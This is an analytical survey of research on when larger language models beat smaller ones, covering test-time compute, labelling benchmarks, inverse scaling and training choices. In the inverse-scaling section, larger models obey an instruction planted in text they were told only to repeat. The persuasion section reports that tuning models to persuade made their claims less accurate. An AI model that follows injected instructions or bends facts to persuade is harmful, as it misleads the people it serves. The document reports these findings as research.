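A model can spend extra tokens on one long chain of thought or on many separate attempts. Long chains help because each pass has to do only a small step, which may be well within a small model's ability. The case for many attempts is a matter of probability. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each independent try, the chance that at least one of n tries is right is:

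1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a model's chance q of solving a problem in one try is 10%, sixteen tries include a right answer 81% of the time, but if q is 0.1%, that falls to less than 2%. Repeated tries can therefore make up for missing ability only on problems the model already solves occasionally.

#### The first statement of the exchange

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared extra computing at answer time with extra parameters on competition maths. They trained a closed Google model, PaLM 2-S*, to revise its own answers, and separately trained a verifier, a model that estimates whether each step of a solution is right. They tested PaLM 2-S* against a model about 14 times larger that answered once.

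To make the comparison fair, they gave both sides the same total computation. For each parameter, writing a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one. If the larger model has M times the parameters, the smaller one can therefore write k times as many tokens for the same total:

k = M + 3 × (M − 1) × (training tokens / tokens written in use)

| Tokens written in use, relative to training tokens | Extra writing allowed for a model 14 times smaller |
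|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

On easy and medium questions, the smaller model with extra tokens usually did better. On the hardest questions, extra tokens helped very little, and the larger model did better. The larger model also compared more favorably as usage grew, because the smaller model's allowance of extra tokens shrank.

Someone who downloads an open model does not pay for its training, so the second term of the formula disappears and the allowance is 14 times. That is close to the smallest allowance in the table, at which the smaller model kept its advantage only on easier questions. The comparison also leaves out the computation for the 2,048 answers the researchers sampled per question to estimate its difficulty and choose the best method.

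#### Small models against much larger ones

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, repeated the idea with open models. Their search methods generated several candidate solutions, in some cases step by step, and a separate scoring model picked among them. These are the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 on MATH-500:

| Model | One attempt | Most common of many answers | Search with a scoring model |
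|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| 7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
| 72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

Search cut the gap between the smallest and largest models from 52 points to 15, and the gap between the 7B and 72B models from 7 points to less than one. Llama 3.2 3B with search scored 75.6%, compared with 71.4% for Llama 3.1 405B in one attempt, and used about 28% less computation by the researchers' count.

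The result is weaker on harder tests. On AIME24, a competition of 30 problems, the 3B model with search solved nine, only two more than the 405B model. A 1B model that also narrowly beat the 405B model on MATH-500 solved only three. The small models also had help from a large one, since the strongest scoring model has 72 billion parameters. When Liu and colleagues used a 7B scoring model instead, Qwen2.5 7B's score fell from 91.0% to 88.0%.

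Developers now build most of this into the model by training it to think at length before it answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the written reasoning of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, scored 92.4% on MATH-500 in a single attempt and solved 19 of the 30 AIME problems, while the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B solved four. A 7B model that thinks can easily beat a 405B model that does not. The distilled model still trailed DeepSeek R1, which also thinks and which scored 97.3% on MATH-500 and solved 24 AIME problems.

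Even smaller models have shown gains. *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter thinking model beat Qwen3 8B and 14B on AIME and several other tests. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) reports that its successor came close to general models of more than 100 billion parameters on search tasks. The looped 4.2 version outscored Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B on a range of agent tasks. All three results come from the developer. The models also differ from their rivals in training as well as in thinking, so the results do not isolate the effect of extra tokens.

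A larger model can also make up for using fewer reasoning tokens. In *Rethinking Model Efficiency* (2026), a large model that gave short answers performed about as well as a small model that added reasoning tokens.

### The exchange in index scores

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis published scores for models with thinking on and off, along with the number of tokens each generated over the full index. These scores come from the older, easier version of the index. The last column is output tokens multiplied by active parameters, a rough measure of the computation used to generate the output.

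| Model | Active parameters | Thinking | Score | Output tokens | Tokens × active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 billion | on | 42 | 98 million | 2.65 × 10^18 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 billion | off | 37 | 25 million | 0.68 × 10^18 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 3 billion | on | 37 | 100 million | 0.30 × 10^18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | on | 39 | 39 million | 1.21 × 10^18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | off | 32 | 7.1 million | 0.22 × 10^18 |
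| Gemma 4 26B | 4 billion | on | 31 | 73 million | 0.29 × 10^18 |

Thinking raised Qwen3.5 27B's score by 5 points and used 73 million more tokens, or about 15 million per point. Gemma 4 31B gained 7 points with 32 million more tokens, or less than 5 million per point. With thinking on, the 397B model in the Qwen3.5 series scored 45, which is 3 points more than the 27B and a smaller gain than the 27B got from thinking.

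The table also has two comparisons between a thinking model and a non-thinking model with more active parameters. Qwen3.5 35B with thinking matched the 27B without it, using a ninth of the active parameters, four times the tokens and less than half the computing. By contrast, Gemma 4 31B without thinking scored a point higher than the 26B model with thinking, and used about a quarter less computing and a tenth of the tokens. The number of thinking tokens needed to make up for fewer active parameters varies, even between models released within months of each other, and depends on how efficiently the developer has trained its models to think. The computing measure excludes the tokens a model reads and the memory it occupies.

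### Falling returns

Accuracy tends to improve less with each further increase in thinking tokens. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-32B on 60 AIME problems with different token budgets. Accuracy was 28.2% with 500 tokens, 37.8% with 2,000, 46.5% with 4,000 and 50.2% with 6,000. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens added 8.7 points, but the next 2,000 added only 3.7.

Recent models have much higher scores but show smaller gains. According to DeepSeek figures cited in *Exstill*, a 2026 paper on chip design, raising V4.1 Flash's thinking setting from 25 to 100 increased its average on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

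The kind of task matters as much as the amount of thinking. In *GIM* (2026), moving leading models from low to medium thinking raised their scores on its ability scale by 0.42 for spatial problems, 0.37 for quantitative ones and 0.31 for logic, but only 0.17 for tasks that consist of meeting a list of constraints. In Kurtulush's tests, written steps added 54 to 68 points in maths but 0 to 4.6 points on two sets of mostly factual exam questions.

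Thinking can also be very wasteful when the answer is short. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested models on setting up mechanical simulations. With thinking, Qwen3.5 27B wrote 21 times as many tokens, while average performance rose only moderately.

### What extra tokens cannot replace

Snell and colleagues tested models on maths because they expected extra computing to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the difficulty lies in using it. Thinking barely helped on Li's factual questions, because reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never stored. Qwen3.5 27B shows the same split in the Artificial Analysis scores. It led GPT-5 at medium setting by 55 to 46 on agent tasks but was far behind on factual recall.

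Size still matters when models are trained to think. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on chess games, then rewarded them for solving puzzles. For a given amount of reward training, a model's loss beforehand predicted its score afterwards. Larger models generally reach a lower loss, so part of the benefit of size carries over. Reward training made models more likely to solve a puzzle on the first attempt, but for all except the smallest model it barely changed how many puzzles they could solve within sixteen attempts. It mostly made existing ability more reliable, although on hard puzzles it also brought out some correct moves that the model had almost never chosen.

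Generating many attempts at a problem helps only if something can recognise the correct one. Tests can check code, and a program can check a proof. For other tasks, the user needs a scoring model, and scoring models miss some kinds of error. Liu and colleagues found that one scoring model gave high scores to short, incorrect solutions, and that two others made search with Llama 3.1 8B less accurate than taking the most common answer.

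Taking the most common answer needs no scoring model, but it works only if the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. It fails when the model has a consistent misconception, or when it lacks the fact a question asks for, because every attempt is then a guess. Repeated revision can also lose correct answers. Snell and colleagues found that it turned about 38% of their model's correct answers back into wrong ones, so they needed a verifier or a vote to keep the correct ones.

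## Tasks where extra size adds little or does harm

Extra parameters add little when small models already score close to the best possible, or when models of every size lack the data or skill a task needs. They do harm when they make a model better at something that leads it away from the right answer.

### Sentiment and topic labels

In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) gave open models of 27 billion to a trillion parameters the same zero-shot labelling tasks. The models had to judge whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative, sort news stories into four topics (AG News), and identify which of 20 old internet discussion groups a message came from (20 Newsgroups). For comparison, the researchers trained a naive Bayes classifier on about 10,000 labelled examples per task. This much older method counts how often words and word pairs appear under each label, then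 picks the label that best fits a new text.

| Model | Total parameters | Amazon reviews | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, trained on labels | n/a | 88.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 97.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 117 billion | 97.4% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 397 billion | 98.0% | 84.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | about 750 billion | 98.0% | 88.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 97.8% | 87.0% |

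On Amazon reviews, the five language models score within 0.6 percentage points of each other, a difference of at most three of the 500 reviews each model labelled. The task is saturated, since the smallest model already does nearly as well as the task allows. Ambiguous or wrong labels may cause some of the remaining errors.

On AG News, the smallest language model (27B) scored highest. With 500 stories, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the 27B model's lead over GLM-5.2 could be chance, and its 4-point lead over the 397B model is borderline significant. On 20 Newsgroups, the 27B model scored 71.8% and the 397B model 66.4%, a statistically significant gap. Sada and colleagues suspect that the larger model writes too much reasoning for such a simple choice, but they did not test this.

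The topic tasks still leave room for improvement, though. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on the labelled examples reached 93.3% on AG News and 76.3% on 20 Newsgroups, higher than the zero-shot models. The zero-shot models probably lack the labellers' conventions, such as whether a story about a chip maker's profits counts as business or technology. A larger model can't infer these conventions from an instruction that doesn't mention them, but a classifier can learn them from labels.

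This also explains how naive Bayes could match the 27B model on both topic tasks. It needed about 10,000 labels to do so, and even then it was almost 10 points behind on Amazon reviews. The AG News tie is less certain than it looks in the table, because naive Bayes classified 2,000 stories and the language models only 500. In another experiment in the same paper, naive Bayes scored 85.6% and the 27B model 88.8%.

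Amazon reviews have been public for years, so the language models may have seen them in training. To check, the researchers tested the models on financial news posts labelled bullish, bearish or neutral. Naive Bayes scored 81.7%, the 27B model 73.0% and the 397B model 63.6%. They conclude that language models lose their advantage on sentiment once memorised answers can't help. But the posts also differ from the reviews in subject and labelling conventions, such as where "neutral" ends, and these differences could explain the result just as well.

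### Languages that the models barely know

Accuracy can also level off far below a perfect score. In *ADAGE*, Haj Ahmed and Grissom (2026) tested 14 open models, from 0.27 to 35 billion parameters, on matching proverbs to situations. They took the proverbs from Arabic, Amharic and Japanese collections instead of translating an English test, and a language model wrote the situations. In one Japanese question, a maths teacher checks exam papers twice before handing them out, and the correct answer, out of four options, is a proverb about tapping a stone bridge before crossing it. For English, the researchers used an existing proverb test with five options.

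| Model | English | Arabic | Amharic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 57.4% | 44.7% | 29.6% | 38% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 79.8% | 65.5% | 28.9% | 77% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 82.0% | 67.4% | 30.7% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 32.0% | 30.0% | 27.8% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.4% | 50.6% | 30.3% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.3% | 65.3% | 39.2% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.0% | 70.1% | 41.3% | 86% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

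In Arabic, Qwen 3 gained 20.8 points between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, but only 1.9 points between 8 and 32 billion. Haj Ahmed and Grissom see this as a limit on reasoning about another culture. But the gains shrank similarly in English, from 22.4 points to 2.2, so the cause is probably the model series or this kind of question.

In Amharic, by contrast, Qwen 3 stayed within a few points of guessing at every size, and the two models in the older Aya series, with 8 and 35 billion parameters, both scored 25%. The researchers conclude that more parameters help only once a model knows a language well enough to follow the question. Gemma 3's results support this, since its score did rise with size, to 41.3%, and its training text probably contained more usable Amharic, though the researchers can't confirm this. Even so, after correction for guessing, Gemma 3 27B scores 0.22 in Amharic, compared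 with 0.60 in Arabic.

Better training data can improve performance as much as a large increase in model size. Aya Expanse 8B, a later model with more careful multilingual training, beat the original Aya 8B by 9.1 points in Arabic and came within a point of the original 35B model. In Amharic, it did no better than the original 8B.

The quality of the Amharic questions is also doubtful. The three language models that vetted them flagged 38% of the test set, partly because the models struggled with Amharic. When Haj Ahmed and Grissom removed the flagged questions, the top five models' scores changed by at most 1.3 points. The Japanese test has only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

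### One job, three different curves

Parts of the same job can respond to model size in very different ways. Babaei Giglou, Auer and D'Souza (2026), in *When Does Bigger Help?*, tested nine open and four closed models on building ontologies for medicine and materials science. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that lists a field's concepts and how they relate. Every model had the same prompts, settings and search system, which fetched ten related ontology entries for each question.

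The work had three parts. Term typing assigns a term to a class, as "aspirin" might go under "drug". Taxonomy discovery asks whether one class is a kind of another. Relation extraction asks whether two classes have some other link, such as one being made of the other. The researchers scored each part with F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that the model accepted):

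F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows F1 for the Qwen3.5 series. The relation scores come from a different materials ontology than the other two columns.

| Qwen3.5 model | Active parameters | Term typing | Taxonomy | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.8 billion | 25.0% | 7.9% | 1.2% |
| 4B | 4 billion | 25.6% | 7.9% | 1.2% |
| 9B | 9 billion | 36.1% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
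| 27B | 27 billion | 58.1% | 12.1% | 1.1% |
| 35B | 3 billion | 33.7% | 19.0% | 1.2% |
| 122B | 10 billion | 39.4% | 23.1% | 1.3% |

The small models accept almost every candidate. The published precision and recall imply that the 0.8B model accepted about 203 classes for 29 terms, including all 29 correct ones, which gave it perfect recall but only 14% precision. The 9B model accepted about 126 classes, and the 27B model about 57, of which 25 were correct. Most of the rise in F1 from 36% for the 9B model to 58% for the 27B model therefore comes from rejecting wrong candidates.

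The largest gains in taxonomy discovery came from the mixture-of-experts models, which did worse than the dense 27B model on term typing. Size made no difference in relation extraction. The 4B model found 34 of the 128 true relations but accepted about 5,500 candidates to do so, and the 122B model did no better. Even GPT-5.5, a closed model, reached only 4.1%. Since every model did poorly, the cause may be the search system or vague definitions of the relations. On another typing test, all nine open models found exactly 48 of the 53 correct classes, most likely because the search system never returned the other five.

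The three typing tests have only 19, 29 and 53 terms. Going from 9B to 27B raised the score by 22 points on the 29-term set but by only 4 and 11 on the others. The newer Qwen3.6 27B fell back to 36.6% on the 29-term set. Babaei Giglou and colleagues attribute this to changes in design or tuning between the two releases, but with so few terms it could also be partly chance.

### Inverse scaling

In the cases so far, size mostly brought too little. Inverse scaling means that results get worse as models grow. To collect examples, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize. They tested 99 submissions on model series from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, most of them base models, and awarded prizes to 11. They sorted the winning tasks by four likely causes:

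| Likely cause | Example | What larger models tended to do |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instruction | Finish "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" | Write "fonder" |
| Training text contains common human mistakes | If John has a pet, it is a dog. John has no dog. Is it right that John has no pet? | Answer "no" |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Is a beagle not a type of dog, or not a type of pigeon? | Answer "dog" |
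| Worked examples mislead | Judge a bet by its odds, after examples in which every good bet won | Judge it by the outcome |

The beagle question shows how extra size can lower accuracy. A small model can't handle the format and answers at random, so it is right about half the time. A larger model identifies beagles as dogs but misses the "not", so it does worse than chance.

One winning task bears directly on security. The model must repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them, and the last sentence contains an instruction. Small models can't do the task at all, but models trained with about 10^21 operations can. Beyond that point, performance worsens because the models start to obey the planted instruction.

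The contest shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are, because only tasks with a downward trend could win. Some results also depend on how the test was built. In the task about John's pet, the right answer to all 1,236 questions is "yes". A model that always says "yes" gets full marks, so the drop from near 100% to near 0% in larger models may partly reflect a change in their default answer.

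#### Recovery at larger sizes

Some downward trends reverse in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest has 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, scores fell and then rose again on six tasks, fell on four, and rose throughout on one.

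Wei and colleagues suggest that models pass through three stages as they get larger. At first they can do neither the real task nor an easier one that resembles it, then they learn the easier one and score worse, and finally they can do the real one. They did not test this hypothesis. Scores often recovered only partly, and on several tasks the largest PaLM model did no better than the smallest, which has a billion parameters.

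Adding one worked example to the prompt also helped. Performance on the four remaining tasks then followed a U-shaped or flat trend as model size increased. When the example included the reasoning, PaLM models of every size answered nearly all the questions about John's pet correctly.

McKenzie and colleagues reported GPT-4's results on five of the tasks. The model answered the questions about John's pet almost perfectly but scored below every GPT-3 model on the memorised quotations, so greater size and tuning had fixed only the first failure.

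Today's open models usually write out their reasoning without being shown an example, which should remove many of the failures that PaLM overcame by writing out its steps. But *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer, so the amount of reasoning may now matter more than the number of parameters.

### More answers, right and wrong

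A larger model can be right more often and still be harder to rely on. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and text editing. They classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant (giving no real answer).

Larger models answered correctly more often. But the share of incorrect answers didn't fall, and among base models it rose considerably, because avoidance shrank faster than correct answers grew. Two invented models show how this works:

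| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong answers as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 40 | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Larger | 60 | 35 | 5 | 88% |

The larger model gives 20 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if the benefit of a right answer is more than three quarters of the harm of a wrong one.

Zhou and colleagues could separate the effects of size and tuning because BLOOM and LLaMA 2 come in matched pairs, with a base and a tuned model at each size. Tuning had the stronger effect, and the tuned versions avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers. Part of this difference arises because the study counts it as avoidance when a base model continues a question with unrelated text, even though this doesn't reflect caution.

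The models also made mistakes on questions that people find easy. No LLaMA model got at least 60% right at the easiest level of any of the five tests, after allowing for guessing. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones as right, and only easy additions and many anagrams were reasonably safe from this error.

The study excluded models that use sophisticated reasoning or outside tools. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar errors from newer models, including o1-preview and Llama 3.1 405B. Because these examples were hand-picked, they show that the problem persisted but not how often it occurs. The later tests of factual recall suggest that how often a model guesses depends more on its tuning than on its size, so developers can probably control the problem.

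### Political persuasion

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 models write short messages on ten US policy issues and measured the effect on the opinions of 25,982 American adults. A message from a model of average size (38 billion parameters) moved opinion by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the fitted trend, each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 2.9 points.

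Persuasiveness probably won't keep rising with model size. A curve that levels off fitted the data better than a steady rise. On that curve, a 3-trillion-parameter model would gain less than one point over a 300-billion-parameter one. Qwen1.5 7B was already not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus, a leading closed model at the time. The only measured message feature that predicted persuasiveness was whether the message was readable, on topic and on the assigned side. The best models already had full marks on it, which is the most likely explanation for the levelling off.

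Extra size can help more in conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade British adults in live chats, with 76,977 participants over three experiments. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points to the persuasive effect.

How developers tuned the models affected persuasiveness more than size did. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers assume are equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points, more than the fitted trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. Monitoring only the largest models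 could therefore miss smaller ones that are just as persuasive.

Telling models to argue with facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies tested, but the tuning and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

### Weak evidence for smaller models

Some studies favour small models partly because of how they select test problems. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) ran 31 models on 1,485 standard test problems and picked out the 115 (7.7%) on which models of up to 10 billion parameters beat those of 70 billion or more. The small models led by 28 points on average on these problems, but some lead was certain because Hakim chose the problems on that basis. Larger models did better on 715 of the other problems.

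Hakim then asked for short answers, which raised the large models' accuracy on the chosen problems by 26 points, and concluded that long-winded answers had been hiding their ability. This is plausible, but the large models had mostly got these problems wrong, so almost any change of prompt would have raised their accuracy somewhat. The most striking claim, that short answers put the large models ahead in maths and science, is based on 13 maths problems and 11 science problems. It would be fairer to choose the problems using one group of models and measure the effect on another.

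Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Efficiency Analysis*, compared 16 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on five tasks and concluded that models of up to 3 billion parameters are the most efficient on all of them. The conclusion depends on a combined score:

score = (accuracy × throughput × memory × latency)^(1/4)

Throughput is how much text the model processes per second, and latency is how long it takes per item or token. Before multiplying the measures, the researchers rescale each one so that the best of the 16 models gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

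Because the scores for each measure are multiplied, a model that comes last on any one measure scores 0 overall. Qwen2.5 72B needs the most memory, so it scores 0 on all five tasks. Small models can also score 0, as Qwen2.5 0.5B does on HellaSwag, where it is the fastest and uses the least memory but is the least accurate.

Three of the four measures favour small models, so accuracy has little influence on the score. On the GSM8K maths problems, Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 0.45 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.07, even though Qwen solved only 38% of the problems and Llama solved 92%.

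A model's score also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Leaving out Qwen2.5 0.5B makes Qwen2.5 1.5B the fastest and smallest model and, by the same formula, raises its GSM8K score from 0.66 to 0.80.

The underlying figures have problems too. Qwen2.5 7B uses 14.3 gigabytes of memory in one test and 7.2 in another, apparently because the researchers recorded memory per graphics card and used different numbers of cards. Phi-3.5 scores 48% on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, slightly below chance, which suggests a problem with how the researchers read its answers.

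The accuracy figures are more useful on their own than in the combined score. Accuracy on film reviews again saturates at small sizes, with Qwen2.5 0.5B at 92% and Qwen2.5 72B at 89%. On easy science questions, the Qwen2.5 series rises from 63% at 0.5 billion parameters to 85% at 1.5 billion and 94% at 72 billion. Whether the last nine points justify the larger model depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, which the combined score doesn't include.

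## Why a smaller model can beat a larger one

Qwen 3.5 9B, tested in 2026 on the US medical licensing questions, easily beat the 2023 score of Llama 2 70B, a model nearly eight times its size. Larger models usually still lead within a generation, but models of every size improved between those dates. Developers trained small models on more text, chose that text more carefully, used larger models to write some of it, and tuned the small models better.

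### Training past the loss-optimal point

About 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that calculation ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added it. They fixed the loss that the model had to reach, then looked for the size and amount of text that needed the least computing over the model's lifetime:

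lifetime operations = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × U

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and U the number of tokens that users will send and receive. A smaller N reduces the compute needed for both training and inference. The smaller model needs a larger D to reach the same loss, but a larger D increases only the training compute. The more people use a model, the smaller it should therefore be.

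Sardana and colleagues calculate that a developer who wants the quality of a loss-optimal model with 30 billion parameters, and expects 10 trillion tokens of use, should instead train a model with 13.6 billion parameters on 2.84 times as much text. Training then takes 29% more computing and use takes 55% less, which cuts the total by 28%. By these figures, the smaller model needs less computing in total once use exceeds about 1.6 times the larger model's training tokens. A smaller model saves little when little use is expected. For the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of use, the best choice is 6 billion parameters trained on 1.18 times as much text.

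Counting operations understates the cost advantage of small models, because hardware runs far below its capacity when it generates text one token at a time. Sardana and colleagues assumed that hardware runs at 1% of its capacity during generation and 50% during training. At 2 trillion tokens of use, a loss-optimal 70-billion-parameter model needs only 1.3% more operations than the best alternative of equal quality, but it costs 36% more.

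All of this relies on the Hoffmann formula, and the runs behind that formula mostly stopped at about 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues therefore trained 47 models, from 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling throughout, though only the smallest model was trained beyond 1,000 tokens per parameter. When they included the longest runs in the fit, the curve became flatter, which means extra text helps less than the usual fits predict. The 13.6-billion-parameter model would therefore probably need more than 2.84 times the text.

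Meta trained its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens and, soon after, its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion. Llama 3 8B therefore received almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, and nearly as much training compute as Llama 2 70B. The table applies the Hoffmann formula and the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues to models of these sizes.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | Loss, Hoffmann formula | Loss, refit |
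|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 1.92 | 1.96 |
| 8 billion | 2 trillion | 1.0 × 10^23 | 2.01 | 2.06 |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.95 | 2.02 |

The extra text closes roughly 70% of the gap to the larger model under the Hoffmann formula, but only a little over a third under the refit. Both figures are extrapolations, and the long training runs by Sardana and colleagues support the lower one. Either way, the 8-billion-parameter model still has a higher loss than the larger one, and needs better text or better tuning to overtake it.

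In April 2024, *The end of the "best open LLM"*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, noted that many open models had stopped training at only 2 to 3 trillion tokens. Scores on the MMLU exam questions followed the amount of computing used in training far more closely than model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training small models well past the loss-optimal point has since become common. Anyone who downloads such a model benefits from the extra training without paying for it.

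Longer training did not stop the largest models from growing. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that the leading closed models had shrunk about tenfold since GPT-4, partly because developers were training smaller models for longer. The best open models at the time had 123 billion and 70 billion parameters. Erdil expected sizes to rise again, and by 2026 the largest open model had 2.8 trillion parameters, although only 104 billion were active for each token.

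### Instruction tuning in 2021 and 2026

At first, instruction tuning seemed to help only large models. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, with ten templates for each, and tuned a 137-billion-parameter Google model on them. With the best template for each dataset, the tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets in zero-shot tests.

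"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tuned five sizes of a model on seven groups of tasks and tested them on three others: factual questions, common sense, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Tuning substantially improved performance on these new tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened it at 8 billion and below.

Results for small models were very different in a July 2026 test. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 open models, with 135 million to 9 billion parameters, on sorting requests by purpose. For example, a voice assistant has to file "Set an alarm for 7am" under setting alarms. The prompt listed all the labels, from 7 to 150 depending on the dataset, and asked for the label alone. The overall score is the average across six groups of zero-shot datasets, eight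 datasets in all, with three older academic datasets counted as one group.

Ganesh and colleagues report that tuning helped in all six of their matched pairs of base and tuned models. Their full ranking contains seven such pairs, and the tuned model ranks higher in each. The last two columns give accuracy on MASSIVE, a set of voice-assistant requests with 60 labels.

| Model | Base, overall | Tuned, overall | Base, MASSIVE | Tuned, MASSIVE |
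|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.205 | 0.274 | 0.234 | 0.342 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.220 | 0.279 | 0.158 | 0.296 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.538 | 0.632 | 0.622 | 0.650 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.485 | 0.508 | 0.604 | 0.438 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.565 | 0.660 | 0.650 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.694 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.632 | 0.644 | 0.688 | 0.642 |

The tuned Qwen2.5 3B scored 0.632, beating every base model of about 7 billion parameters and tying with the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that tuning outweighs moderate differences in size, and the table supports that if "moderate" means about a factor of two. Tuning added 0.05 on average. Going from 3 to 7 billion parameters added 0.06 to the base Qwen model's score and nothing to the tuned one's. But going from 0.5 to 3 billion added more than 0.3 to both, far more than tuning added to any model.

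The gain from tuning is also uneven across datasets. On MASSIVE, four of the seven base models beat their tuned versions, and the 17-point drop for Llama 3.2 3B is too large to be chance. Some of the overall gain may reflect format rather than understanding, because scoring requires an exact label and gives no credit to a base model that picks the right purpose but words it differently. Tuning does not guarantee usable labels either, as the tuned SmolLM2 1.7B scored 0.036, far below smaller tuned models.

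#### What changed in between

Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 tasks had filled the small models' capacity. They did not test this, and a rough count makes it doubtful for the 8-billion-parameter model. Tuning used 246 million tokens (30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens). With a vocabulary of 32,000, a token carries at most 15 bits on average, so the tuning text held at most 3.7 billion bits. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, 8 billion parameters can store 16 billion bits.

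Narrow tuning data is a more likely cause. Wei and colleagues found that results on new kinds of task kept improving as they added more groups of tasks to the tuning data, and had not levelled off at seven groups. Developers now tune on instructions far more varied than those in a few dozen academic datasets. They also start from small base models trained on much more text.

The two tests also differed in how familiar their tasks were. Wei and colleagues counted a task as unseen only if the tuning data included nothing of the same type, so a model tested on judging whether one sentence follows from another had not been tuned on any examples of that task. The 2026 test had models sort requests into categories, which is a common commercial use, and current tuning data very probably includes similar tasks. The 2026 result therefore shows that tuning makes small models better at a familiar kind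 of task, but not whether it helps them with unfamiliar ones.

The test includes no model above 9 billion parameters, so it cannot show whether a small tuned model would beat a base model with 70 billion parameters, or whether tuning still helps larger models more. Most of its models date from 2023 and 2024.

### The text a model learns from

Two models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, can still perform differently because of what the tokens contain. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's design and the make-up of its training text matter, using 92 open base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. Where developers had published little about the training text, the researchers had the model write freely and classified the results, assuming that a model's output resembles what it trained on.

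They then trained a program to predict each model's test scores, first from size and number of training tokens alone, then from all the recorded features. The table gives the average error in percentage points on four of the tests. The first column is the error from always guessing the median score.

| Test | Median guess | Size and tokens only | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
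| MMLU, zero-shot | 12.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
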